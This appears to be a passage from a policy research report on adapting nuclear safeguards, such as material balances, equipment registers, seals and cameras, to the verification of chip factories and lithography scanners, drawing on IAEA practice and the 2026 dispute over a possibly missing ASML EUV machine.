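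Enrichment plants are a relatively easy case. The expected uncertainty for plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel is 1%, five times the figure for enrichment plants. Lyman cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the large Japanese plant at Rokkasho, where a yearly balance could reliably reveal only losses above 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

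### Uranium that stays in the pipes

Some of the MUF is uranium that is still in the plant. If air leaks into the pipes, uranium hexafluoride forms deposits inside them, and the clean metal surfaces of a new plant also take up uranium when the gas first touches them. More collects in crevices and low points. Engineers call this material hold-up. It was recorded as a receipt, but nobody can weigh it, so it looks like a loss.

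Operators can clean out as much material as possible before the inventory and estimate the rest by measuring radiation through the pipe walls. Waste is also hard to measure. The glossary's expected uncertainty is 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for waste stores. A waste store containing 100 kg of uranium-235 would have a standard deviation of 25 kg, more than that of the whole plant in the 1,000-tonne example.

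Hold-up can keep a material balance open for years. Lyman describes a fuel factory at Tokaimura, Japan, where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator had an instrument for measuring the deposits in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg if all 69 kg was still there. That exceeds the 8 kg significant quantity, so the IAEA could not rule out a diversion on these measurements alone. It wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

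An operator could exploit this ambiguity to divert material. The glossary describes an operator who removes material, lets the loss appear in the MUF, and relies on the uncertainty being large enough to cover it. The operator could also overstate how much uranium was discarded as waste, bringing the MUF back to an acceptable value. Inspectors therefore need to check the waste leaving the plant as well as the product.

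### Checking the plant's workload

A material balance cannot detect undeclared uranium if the operator removes everything made from it, because the declared figures still balance. At some plants, the IAEA therefore compares declared production with the amount of enrichment the centrifuges could have done.

The measure for this is separative work, which has units of mass and expresses how much effort a given separation takes. For the flows in the example it is

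$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

with the shares of uranium-235 written as fractions. This gives about 745 tonnes of separative work for the year. If the plant's design would have allowed 800 tonnes, the remaining 55 could have produced about 8 tonnes of undeclared product at 4.5%, containing 360 kg of uranium-235. Spare capacity is not evidence of cheating, but inspectors would want to know why it was idle.

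The check is fairly coarse. Making 75 kg of uranium-235 in the form of 4.5% product takes only 11.5 tonnes of separative work, or 1.5% of the year's total. To detect this, inspectors would have to know the plant's real capacity, and how much of it the operator used, to better than 1.5%. *Evolution of material balance evaluation at gas centrifuge enrichment plants*, by Portaix and Fischer, reports that operators have changed their production patterns and inventories in response to the market, which complicated the IAEA's evaluation of their balances. The agency responded by developing indicators more sensitive to small changes in how a plant runs.

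### A balance for wafers

Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits in their proposal for inspecting chip factories, but they do not set out a material balance. The version here is inferred from nuclear practice. Its simplest form counts wafers:

$$\text{wafers unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{blanks received} - \text{finished} - \text{scrapped} - \text{closing stock}.$$

A factory that starts 30,000 wafers a month starts 360,000 a year. The batch of 10,000 accelerators from the previous section needs 461 wafers, about 0.13% of that total. If a wafer takes three months to go through the factory, roughly 90,000 are in process at any moment, a far larger share of the yearly flow than in a centrifuge plant.

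Factories also scrap wafers that break or that a machine has spoiled. Suppose they scrap 1%, or 3,600 a year. To hide 461 other wafers among them, an operator would have to report a scrap rate of 1.13% instead of 1%. Somebody reading the monthly figures would be unlikely to notice the difference.

The factory tests the dies after the last process step, and the balance could continue by counting them. Suppose all the wafers carry accelerator dies, with 62 dies per wafer and a 70% yield as before. The year's 356,400 finished wafers then hold about 22 million dies, of which 15.5 million work. Reporting a yield of 69.9% instead of 70% would hide about 22,000 working dies, more than the 20,000 needed for the undeclared batch.

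Inspectors at an enrichment plant can check the operator's records against a known figure, because natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235 regardless of what the operator reports. A chip factory's yield has no such fixed value. It depends on the design, the machines and how well the engineers understand the process, and it can change from week to week, so an inspector who knew last month's yield exactly would still not know this month's to a tenth of a percentage point.

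### What conservation does for an inspector

The problem so far has been that the batch is small compared with the normal variation in a factory. Better records could reduce that problem. The deeper problem is that the wafer balance tracks the wrong thing.

An enrichment plant moves uranium-235 from the tails into the product but cannot create it, so every kilogram that somebody removes must be missing from where it would otherwise have been. An operator who diverts declared material can either let the shortage appear as material unaccounted for (MUF) or lie about the contents of a cylinder. That cylinder is still at the plant, where an inspector can weigh it and measure its enrichment.

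This is why inspectors can learn something about a cascade hall without seeing every pipe in it. They do not need to guess how the uranium left, or even suspect that it did. Lyman describes an accident at Thorp, a British plant that separated plutonium from spent fuel, where a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. The first warning came in March 2005, when the staff who kept the plant's nuclear accounts noticed that the amount measured at the plant did not match the amount in the fuel sent there. The warning was very late, since the leak had begun eight months earlier, but the staff had found a loss that nobody was looking for.

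Silicon is conserved too, but weighing it would not show which chips a factory had printed. A standard 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the 461 wafers contain 59 kg of silicon, which an inspector could in principle check for with a scale. A wafer of phone processors weighs practically the same as a wafer of accelerators. The chips differ in their patterns, and no conservation law applies to patterns. A blank wafer contains no accelerators to use up, and a reticle can print the same image many thousands of times, so printing an undeclared accelerator does not reduce the declared stock.

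Let $N$ be the number of finished wafers and $A$ the number that carry a restricted design. The wafer balance can establish $N$, but about $A$ it shows only that

$$0 \le A \le N.$$

Enrichment conserves uranium-235, which is also the quantity that the agreement limits, but in a chip factory the conserved and limited quantities differ. The factory's wafers still set an upper bound on how many accelerators it can produce. In the example, that bound is 7.7 million a year, which is too high to be much help in determining whether the factory made 10,000.

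Material accountancy also has limits at an enrichment plant. Besides using undeclared feed, the operator could enrich declared uranium much further than declared, and no uranium-235 would be missing if all of it stayed on site. The IAEA covers over-enrichment by measuring enrichment levels and visiting the cascade halls. The chip factory lacks the additional protection that a material balance gives against diversion.

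The comparison with separative work transfers better because it checks capacity and doesn't depend on conservation. The counterpart of separative work is scanner time. With 20 EUV layers and 200 wafers an hour, 360,000 wafers take 36,000 scanner-hours, or about four scanners running all year. The undeclared batch would add 46 hours, or about 11 hours a year on each machine, which the operator could easily attribute to maintenance or reprinted layers. Inspectors would need to account for scanner time to within 0.13%, compared with 1.5% for separative work in the enrichment example. They could do much better with a trustworthy log of every exposure, but they would then be relying on the log rather than on total scanner time.

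### Counting wafers one by one

Wafers are discrete objects, so a factory can number each one and count them without measurement error. The IAEA distinguishes between plants that handle nuclear material in bulk and plants that keep it in separate items, such as the fuel assemblies of a power reactor. In an area with only separate items, the MUF should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other result. By this standard a chip factory is easier to account for than an enrichment plant, because even one missing wafer in 360,000 is a discrepancy, while 14 kg of missing uranium-235 may be measurement error.

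The reply is right about theft. If inspectors have a reliable list of wafer numbers and someone removes 461 wafers without recording it, a full count will show exactly which ones are missing. A mailbox like those used at enrichment plants would stop the operator from editing the list afterwards.

Numbering wafers also helps inspectors detect good wafers falsely recorded as scrap, provided that the factory must keep its scrapped wafers until inspectors have seen them. Suppose the records show 4,061 scrapped wafers, but 461 of them were good and have left the building. If the operator has not replaced them, counting the scrap will reveal that they are missing. If the operator has substituted worthless wafers, inspectors who can recognise a substitute need to check only 27 wafers at random for a 95% chance of finding one. The IAEA's experience with waste suggests that inspectors should arrange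 to verify scrap from the start, because unverified discards can easily hide a loss. Broken wafers would be harder to check, since someone would have to match the fragments to a number.

Dies that fail the test need similar treatment, because a die that is not good enough to sell may still do useful calculations. The IAEA likewise keeps an enrichment plant's tails in the accounts because they still contain uranium-235. In the example, the factory would have 6.6 million rejected dies a year. If 20,000 of them were actually good, inspectors would have to retest about 1,000 rejects to have a 95% chance of finding a good one. That is manageable, but they would need the test equipment and enough knowledge of the design to interpret the results.

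Counting works less well against undeclared blanks, because a list of numbered wafers includes only those that somebody entered on it. An operator could bring in 461 extra blanks, process them and take them out, and the declared wafers would all still be there. This is equivalent to undeclared feed at an enrichment plant, but the input is easier to get. The IAEA follows uranium between facilities and matches one site's shipments with another's receipts, whereas blank wafers are ordinary goods used throughout the chip industry. To close this gap, an agreement would have to bring wafer manufacturers into the accounts, or inspectors would have to watch the points where wafers enter the production line.

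False labels are harder still to detect. The operator could record 461 wafers as phone processors, print accelerators on them and ship them to a cooperative customer. Every wafer number would be on the list, and the count would be correct.

Reactor fuel raises a similar problem, because a fuel assembly keeps the same identification number while plutonium builds up inside it. But the operator can calculate the amount of plutonium from the power the reactor has generated, and inspectors can check the result. There is no similar way to work out the design on a particular wafer from a chip factory's operation.

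Inspectors would therefore have to examine the wafers. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 461, they would need to check about 2,300 of the year's 356,400 finished wafers, or just over 190 a month. For the 50% detection probability that the IAEA uses for cylinders, they would need to check about 540 a year. Neither number is unreasonable for a factory of this size, if the inspectors can recognise a restricted design and can choose from all the wafers before any leave.

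The timing of inspections matters more for wafers than for uranium. A cylinder that is short of uranium-235 will still be short next year if it stays in storage, so an inspector who misses the shortfall may get another chance to find it. But when mislabelled wafers leave the factory, the evidence leaves with them.

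## Counting the machines themselves

A mislabelled wafer can leave a chip factory within weeks, but the scanner that printed it usually stays for years. An agreement could list every scanner and have inspectors check that each one is where its owner says it is. The parties could learn from the list how many machines each of them has, and so roughly how much each could produce, but not what the machines print.

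Modern nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium rather than machines. But some nuclear rules also cover equipment, and they are a closer precedent for scanners than the material balance is.

### Nuclear rules for equipment

The IAEA has two main types of safeguards agreement, named after the circulars that set out their terms. INFCIRC/153 agreements are for Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons, and cover all nuclear material in peaceful use. The older INFCIRC/66 agreements cover particular items, which can include equipment and facilities as well as material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, still have INFCIRC/66 agreements.

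Many of these older agreements began with a sale. A country that exported a reactor wanted assurance about its use, so the buyer accepted inspections of the reactor and of the nuclear material it used or produced. A scanner agreement could copy this arrangement, with the buyer of a listed scanner accepting inspections of the machine and monitoring of the wafers exposed on it.

INFCIRC/66 is less useful as a guide to what inspectors should do once they reach the machine. In a 1980 overview of its safeguards, the IAEA explained that it had to judge in each case whether its checks on nuclear material were enough to safeguard the equipment too. In a nuclear plant they often might be, because machines that have processed only declared uranium have not made a bomb. Inspectors would have to check a lithography scanner itself, because even a complete count of its wafers would not show which chip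 designs were printed on them.

Another provision worth copying from the INFCIRC/153 agreements is their aim of detecting diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", which means the IAEA does not have to work out what a state did with missing material. With similar wording, a scanner's unexplained absence would be enough for a violation, without proof that the machine was printing accelerators.

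Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more than nuclear material. They describe the scale of operations at each place that makes centrifuge rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges. Every three months they report their exports of listed equipment, with the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the details. Under a similar system for scanners, the Netherlands and Japan would report each sale, and the buyer's government would confirm that the machine had arrived.

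The Additional Protocol doesn't require a state to list every centrifuge it owns, or to report again when an imported part moves to another site. It also forbids the IAEA to check declarations mechanically or systematically. Inspectors generally ask to see a centrifuge workshop when they have a question about a declaration or find an inconsistency. A scanner register whose totals had to balance every year would therefore go beyond what most states accept for nuclear equipment.

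The nearest thing to a register is the IAEA's list of essential equipment for each plant, which is the equipment the plant needs to do its declared work. The IAEA treats a plant as able to do that work from the time essential equipment arrives until inspectors verify that the equipment has been removed or disabled. Under the Additional Protocol, a plant that has shut down and sent away its uranium is "closed-down", and it becomes "decommissioned" only when its essential equipment has been removed or made inoperable.

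Inspectors should know about the plant well before any equipment arrives. The IAEA reminds designers of enrichment plants that a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build.

A chip factory could count as capable from the day its first listed scanner arrives. This rule is cautious, because the factory also needs many other machines, but the date is easy to check. The owner could not take a scanner off the list just by reporting that it had broken down.

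### Why scanners are easier to count than centrifuges

A single centrifuge hardly matters. In Boyer's model of Natanz, 8,856 centrifuges do about 8,600 kg of separative work a year, slightly less than 1 kg each. Making one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, at the model's tails assay, takes about 4,600 kg. One missing centrifuge would need more than 4,700 years to do that much work. A secret plant with a realistic chance of making a bomb within a year would need thousands of machines, or fewer if it started with LEU.

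States and companies that enrich uranium often make their own centrifuges, so there may be no outside seller with a list of them. The IAEA counted Iran's rotors and bellows for some years under the 2015 nuclear deal, but that was a special arrangement.

One scanner, by contrast, could expose enough wafers for 1.9 million accelerators a year under the assumptions used earlier, if its owner had the rest of a factory. ASML has produced only 340 EUV machines, 26 of which have been decommissioned, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. ASML sells the machines to other companies, so both the seller and the buyer have a record of each one.

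The machines' size also makes them easier to count. An EUV scanner weighs 180 tons and travels on several aircraft, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. An operator might move a small item between inspections so that it is counted at two sites. Nobody could do that with a working scanner, so inspectors would not have to visit every factory at once.

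Random sampling would save little work here. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing machine among 314, inspectors would need to check 299, so they might as well check them all. At five machines a day, a team would finish the count in 63 working days. A small inspectorate could realistically do this because a handful of chipmakers own most of the machines.

Keeping the list current would not be hard either. ASML (2026) sold 153 new lithography systems of all kinds and 17 used ones in the first half of the year. That makes 170 entries in six months, plus the sales of Nikon and other makers. Every owner would have to report transfers too, because a private resale might never appear in the manufacturer's accounts.

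### What a register would record

This register is inferred from nuclear practice. Each entry would give the machine's manufacturer, model, serial number, owner, exact location and status. Status is included because a scanner can spend months or years neither in use nor retired.

| Status | When it applies | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Built | From final assembly until dispatch | The machine at the manufacturer's site |
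| In transit or installation | From dispatch until it exposes its first wafer | Reports from both governments, then the machine on arrival |
| In use | While it can expose wafers | The machine and its main modules |
| Idle or stored | While an owner could restore it to use | The machine, which stays on the list |
| Retired | After the destruction of an essential module | The destruction itself, or the remains |

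ASML's published totals show why the intermediate categories matter. They list 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 in retirement, but none in transit or being installed. ASML can build around 65 standard EUV systems in 2026, according to figures in IO+'s *ASML beats forecasts lifts outlook as AI demand surges*. If shipping and installation took three months, about 16 machines would be at one of those stages at any time. ASML may count these as operating or leave them out until the customer has accepted them, and an inspector would have to know which.

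According to Tom's Hardware, China's SMIC bought an EUV machine that never left the Netherlands. The totals do not show whether that machine is among the 314, the 26 or neither. This is probably only a bookkeeping question, but in a nuclear inventory someone would have to resolve it.

A serial number is also less informative than it seems, because owners repair and upgrade their scanners for years. In the first half of 2026, ASML earned €5.25 billion, 29% of its sales, from machines its customers already had. The collector, the mirror that gathers the EUV light, wears out, and owners replace it about once a year, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*, which gives no source for the figure. After ten years, a machine may have the same serial number but few of its original working parts. Enough of the removed parts might make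 up most of a second machine.

The register could deal with this by listing the main modules separately, such as the light source, the projection optics and the stage that moves the wafer. For each type of module $m$, let $u_m$ be the number that manufacturers have made and inspectors cannot find. A hidden scanner needs at least one of every type, so the number $K$ that somebody could assemble from missing modules is limited by the scarcest:

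$$K \le \min_m u_m.$$

Inspectors could therefore track one indispensable module instead of all of the roughly 100,000 components in an EUV scanner. If they could account for every unit of that module, nobody could build a complete machine from the missing parts, even if hundreds of other modules had disappeared. The collector would be a poor choice, because the world's EUV owners would discard about 300 of them a year. The projection optics are a better choice, because ASML gets them from a single supplier, the German company Zeiss.

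This limit no longer holds if a state learns to make the chosen module itself. Inspectors who accounted strictly for Zeiss optics would still miss a scanner with Chinese mirrors. They would do well to track two or three modules that depend on different skills, so that a breakthrough in one field does not make the whole count useless.

Retirement needs a similarly physical definition. An owner might call a scanner decommissioned because it is no longer profitable to run, but another company, or a government that cared little about cost, could restart it. The essential-equipment rule suggests keeping the scanner on the list until inspectors have seen an essential module destroyed. Owners could still sell the remaining modules as spares, as long as the listed ones kept their own entries.

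### Which machines belong on the list

A list of only EUV scanners would have a few hundred entries, nearly all in countries friendly to the United States. Figures in the American Enterprise Institute report by Fedasiuk and Torres show why the list should also include immersion DUV scanners, which project light through a layer of water.

SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips made on such machines in 2022. To estimate what China could do now, Fedasiuk and Torres start with ASML's worldwide shipments in 2024, which included 129 of the most capable immersion scanners. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales that year, so they probably received about 90 of the 129. Each scanner can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it runs continuously.

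A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen need two to four exposures each when the factory has no EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could support several million wafers a year. They consider this far more than Huawei needed for the 800,000 accelerators it reportedly shipped in 2025. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, and they think China's whole fleet of several hundred immersion scanners will almost certainly be able to print that many.

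The estimate of several million wafers looks generous, because it assumes machines that hardly ever stop, and some of the 90 surely went to factories that make memory or ordinary chips. But even under much harsher assumptions, Huawei is unlikely to run short of DUV scanners, though it might still run short of memory or packaging. Suppose every wafer needs 116 exposures (68 single ones, plus 12 layers with four each) and holds 62 dies, of which only 20% work, the lowest yield that Fedasiuk and Torres mention for the more difficult 5-nanometre process. Then 1.6 million good dies need about 129,000 wafers and 15 million exposures. Just over six scanners could do that running without a break, or about a dozen at half speed.

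By the same figures, one missing immersion scanner running at half speed could expose about 10,000 wafers a year, enough for some 64,000 accelerators with two dies each. That is more than six times the batch of 10,000 accelerators considered earlier. The owner would again need a hidden factory to use the scanner, but an immersion scanner is important enough to have its own entry.

To preserve the American lead in AI, Fedasiuk and Torres recommend that the United States and its allies deny advanced scanners to all of China and stop servicing the immersion machines already there. They do not propose inspections. A safeguards agreement would need China's consent, which China would hardly give in return for losing its machines. Their evidence about what DUV scanners can do is still useful, even to readers who reject their policy.

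They would also regulate scanners by measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture, immersion and overlay accuracy (how precisely the machine lines up one layer with the next). This is useful because a buyer's statement that a scanner is for older chips would not affect whether it is listed. The Additional Protocol similarly defines a centrifuge rotor tube as a thin-walled cylinder between 75 and 400 mm in diameter.

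A sensible list would therefore include all EUV scanners and the immersion DUV scanners above a stated performance, and could probably leave out the older DUV machines that work without water. ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners in 2024, so listing only the 129 most capable would cut that year's DUV entries by about two-thirds. The list would need regular revision, because upgrades can raise a machine's performance above the threshold after its sale.

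Ending servicing, as proposed, would make any list of the machines harder to keep. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and in China ASML's engineers often do it on site. On each visit, they could also confirm that the scanner is still there and record its modules.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, includes a servicing ban. Critics warn that Chinese chipmakers could respond by taking apart, modifying and copying their scanners, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories. A government that hoped to inspect them one day would have good reason to keep the maintenance visits going.

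### The dispute over a missing EUV machine

In 2026 ASML had to defend its count of EUV scanners to the American government. The company has never had permission to ship one to China. In June the Bloomberg journalists Hawkins and Leonard reported, in *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met with ASML's leaders several times and raised his concern that one of the machines might have reached China anyway. Their account relied on anonymous sources with knowledge of the talks.

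After a meeting in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". It gave totals of 314 and 26 machines, with none in China. ASML added that it could automatically detect a lost connection or abnormal behaviour in its EUV machines, and that customers could not move one without ASML's help.

Senior American officials told Hawkins and Leonard they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could be used in them. The officials would not show the evidence or say whether they had seen signs of a complete machine. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

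Part of this disagreement may be about wording. Some components might fit both EUV and DUV scanners, and ASML could legally have sent those to China for DUV machines. The officials would then be right that the parts "could be used" in an EUV scanner, and ASML would be right that they weren't specially designed for one. This would not explain the transport equipment, which ASML also denied shipping. Still, an agreement needs a list of named modules, because without one the parties could keep arguing about what "specially designed" means.

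By early July, nobody had published evidence for the American claim. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told The Economist that his government was not investigating it at the time. People briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". A columnist quoted by Asia Times suggested that American officials might have mistaken DUV equipment or EUV parts for a whole EUV system.

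ASML is probably right that no complete machine is in China. Many industry experts consulted by The Economist thought such a shipment highly unlikely, and anyone who stole a scanner probably couldn't run it for long without ASML's engineers. But this argument shows only that a shipment is implausible, and it relies heavily on what ASML says about its own product.

An independent inventory could have replaced much of that argument with a count, without inspectors having to enter China. If ASML has made exactly 340 machines and inspectors have found all 340 elsewhere, China has none of them. Inspectors would have had a finite list of places to visit, most of them in countries on good terms with Washington, instead of having to prove a negative about a very large country, as ASML was trying to do.

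The count would be only as reliable as the figure of 340. If a company secretly sold a machine and left it off the list, inspectors would still find every listed machine in its place. They could check the figure against records that ASML does not control, such as the number of optics sets Zeiss has delivered, customs declarations and air freight companies' accounts. Spare optics would complicate the comparison, but inspectors would have reason to ask about a whole unexplained set.

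A seller's records are still the natural place to start. The IAEA regards a state's own accounting system as a prerequisite for efficient inspections but not a substitute for them, because the state might be diverting material. ASML similarly has the best information about its machines but a lot to lose from an unwelcome finding. DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025.

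Officials in the Biden administration were already frustrated that ASML had sped up deliveries of DUV machines to China before new restrictions took effect. This helps explain why officials in Washington were not satisfied with ASML's word, though the sales were legal and are not evidence of smuggling.

Remote monitoring has a similar limitation. If a scanner reports to ASML every day, ASML can be fairly sure that it is still running. An outsider who receives only ASML's summary has to trust that the company has included every machine and has not altered the data, and also that the signal comes from the stated place, because a network connection doesn't prove location. An independent body would need to receive the data directly from the machines, in a form that neither ASML nor the owner could change.

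A lost signal would have many innocent explanations. If each of the 314 machines went offline once a month for maintenance or a network fault, inspectors would see about ten interruptions a day. They could ignore the short ones, because nobody can dismantle and remove a 180-ton scanner in an afternoon. An interruption of several days would warrant a phone call, and a longer one would warrant a visit.

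Monitoring would be least useful for the parts that the American officials complained about, since a module in a crate sends no signal. Most of the 26 decommissioned machines presumably send none either. They no longer need ASML's engineers to keep them running, and their parts might be valuable to anyone trying to build an EUV scanner. Silicon Canals reports that a team in Shenzhen, which has built a prototype EUV machine, reverse-engineered components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. If inspectors had time to check only one part of the inventory, they should choose those 26 machines and ask to see what is left of each.

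## Containment, surveillance and trade secrets

A scanner module in a crate sends no signal to its maker, but an inspector can seal the crate and check a year later whether anyone has opened it. The IAEA calls this kind of measure containment and surveillance. Containment is a physical structure, such as a wall, pipe or steel cylinder, that makes it hard to reach something unnoticed. Inspectors put seals on its openings. Surveillance means watching, in person or with instruments such as cameras. An operator could break a seal in seconds, but its purpose is to leave evidence of the break.

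Durst and colleagues explain that the standard safeguards agreement treats material accountancy as the fundamental measure, and containment and surveillance as important complements. A camera can show that nobody has touched a cylinder since last month, but not how much uranium-235 was inside to begin with. Inspectors therefore measure the contents first, then seal the cylinder so that they do not have to repeat the measurement on every visit. They would have to rely more on seals and cameras at a chip factory than at an enrichment plant, because a wafer balance reveals little about which chips the factory has printed.

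### What inspectors seal and film

Most of the seals at an enrichment plant are on uranium cylinders. After verifying a cylinder, inspectors may put one seal over its valve and another over the drain plug at the other end. They check for tampering by replacing randomly chosen seals. During the yearly inventory they replace hundreds, because sealed cylinders of depleted tails accumulate on site and may stay there for years. To save effort, the IAEA has proposed putting electronic seals on groups of cylinders and monitoring them remotely.

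Inspectors also seal their own equipment, including sample cabinets, lockers and camera housings. The certified weights for checking the operator's scales need seals too, because an operator who altered a weight could make a faulty scale pass. The IAEA advises designers to build the attachment points for seals into the original structure, because somebody might otherwise remove the whole fixture with the seal intact. Scanners already in use may have no such points, so their maker would probably have to help add them.

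Enrichment plants have relatively few cameras. Inspectors commonly use temporary ones during the yearly inventory, while staff keep moving cylinders to and from the feed and withdrawal stations, where cylinders connect to the process. Inspectors point the cameras at each station's loading area to detect whether anyone swaps one cylinder for another.

Durst and colleagues write that cameras are generally not permitted in the cascade halls, where an operator could make weapons material, unless the national authorities make an exception. The IAEA's later guidance is less restrictive and suggests that suitably placed surveillance could detect changes to a cascade. But the IAEA, the state and the operator negotiate a separate document for each plant, which can specify where every camera goes, so the cascade halls usually have no cameras.

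### How inspectors got into the cascade hall

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official recalls that inspectors were at first refused entry to the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo. They could stay outside, but from there they could not give any assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further. Disagreements over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard approach for centrifuge plants for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

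The project in Walker's title began in November 1980, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1984). It brought together six states with centrifuge technology: Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which jointly ran the enrichment company Urenco, plus the United States, Japan and Australia. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

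In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of measurement methods, locations and objectives for a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. They judged 84 practicable and drew up ten example strategies. In the most open arrangement, inspectors would install radiation monitors in the cascade building and service them in person. Under a more restrictive option, plant staff would replace sealed parts of the monitors while inspectors checked the signals from elsewhere. Staff could also carry sealed instruments around the hall while the inspector waited outside, but the inspector would need proof of where each measurement was taken. Gordon and colleagues doubted that this option was practicable.

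The three Urenco partners had trouble agreeing even among themselves. Walker found that by late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch government would make its own arrangement with inspectors for Almelo. He thinks the partnership probably slowed the negotiations, but that sharing the plants among three countries did more for non-proliferation than a quicker agreement would have.

After two and a half years, the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls without warning, but only a limited number of times and for agreed activities, and the operator may conceal the centrifuge design. Durst and colleagues put the usual number at 4 to 14 visits a year. Inspectors typically ask to enter within two hours of giving notice, which leaves staff time to cover a display but probably not to undo changes to the pipework. In some countries the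 arrangement excludes nights, weekends and holidays, so a dishonest operator would know when inspectors could not come.

The bargain seems to have worked well enough for the plants. *The development and experience of safeguards*, an account of Urenco's Dutch and German sites, reports that inspections had become efficient, although measurements in the cascade halls were still a problem.

### Showing the pipes and hiding the rotors

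The compromise is possible because inspectors do not need to know how a centrifuge works. The most sensitive parts, such as the rotor and its bearings, sit inside a casing. Inspectors need to see the pipes outside it, since an operator might reconnect them to make HEU.

An operator can plan a fixed route through the hall that passes the relevant pipes and keeps sensitive equipment out of view. If the route is not enough, staff can put up curtains or covers, which is known as shrouding. The IAEA's guidance treats shrouding as a fallback. This is sensible because an inspector cannot tell whether a curtain hides a trade secret or an undeclared pipe.

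Drawings and photographs need protection too. Inspectors compare the hall with reference photographs to see whether anything has changed, but the album would also help somebody trying to build an enrichment plant. It normally stays on site in an enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the state. Neither side can open it alone without leaving evidence, which keeps the state from secretly replacing a photograph and inspectors from taking the album away.

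The Additional Protocol allows extra visits but gives the state the right to manage inspectors' access during them. The state must say in advance what it wants to protect and why, and inspectors must still be able to do enough to rule out undeclared activity. If the operator hides too much, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Durst and colleagues say inspectors would then typically make another visit after the parties had clarified the limits.

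These protections cover commercial secrets as well as military ones. The preamble in the UK government's *UK IAEA Protocol Agreement Application Safeguards Non Proliferation Nuclear Weapons* (2024) restates the IAEA's duty to take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Negotiators could use almost the same wording for a chip factory, though it would be harder to carry out.

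### Replacing cameras with data at Georges Besse II

Georges Besse II, in southern France, is one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world. Its first safeguards arrangement required monthly inspections, and the operator, Orano, had to keep newly received and newly filled cylinders on site until inspectors had a chance to check them. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues write in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* that inspectors at a plant this size cannot practically keep every cylinder in use under seals and cameras.

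The inspectorates therefore receive readings every ten minutes from scales built into the feed and withdrawal stations. The parties limited the frequency because more detailed data might reveal commercial information or how the centrifuges perform. Inspectors also receive data from the plant's main scales and from instruments that measure enrichment. All the data goes directly into the inspectors' custody, so the operator cannot revise it later. Protections against malicious code shield the plant's own computers from the inspectors' system.

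The inspectors' software checks whether the uranium leaving the feed cylinders matches the uranium entering the product and tails cylinders. It can also plot how each cylinder filled, which makes it harder to pass off another heavy material as uranium hexafluoride. Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for a monthly visit, and the IAEA has cut its inspection days by 60%. Euratom kept its inspection effort unchanged and maintains the data system, so that cut partly depends on a second inspectorate.

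Work on the new approach began in 2008, and the IAEA adopted it only in November 2020. Vial and colleagues gave their favourable verdict just a few months later, and they had helped develop the system as staff of the inspectorates and French authorities involved. They still regard unannounced visits to the cascade halls as essential, partly because inspectors need to check that the data is genuine.

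### Which boundary to watch in a chip factory

Scher and Thiergart propose cameras for chip factories, but what the cameras would achieve depends on where they point. The table covers four boundaries, based on inference from nuclear practice.

| Boundary | What inspectors might notice | What they would miss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory exits | A scanner or a large module leaving | Undeclared printing inside | Modules leave for ordinary repairs |
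| Scanner bay, the floor around the machine | People opening the machine or moving crates | Which design it prints | The view includes the factory's process and the scanner's interior |
| Scanner casing | Somebody reaching the internal modules | Anything printed in normal operation | Maintenance breaks the seals |
| Ports for wafers and reticles | How many wafers go in, and with which reticle | A reticle with a false label | The record reveals customers' orders |

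Scanner casings would have to be unsealed for maintenance more often than tails cylinders, which can stay closed for years. By the figures given earlier, an immersion scanner needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and an EUV scanner needs a new collector mirror about once a year. If scanners were opened only for this work, a factory with 20 of them would need at most about 40 new seals a year. Inspectors at enrichment plants already replace hundreds of seals during a single inventory.

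Those figures cover only particular jobs, and engineers presumably open the machines for smaller repairs in between. If they opened each of the 20 scanners once a week, inspectors would have to deal with 1,040 broken seals a year, or nearly three a day. At that rate the factory would need inspectors permanently on site.

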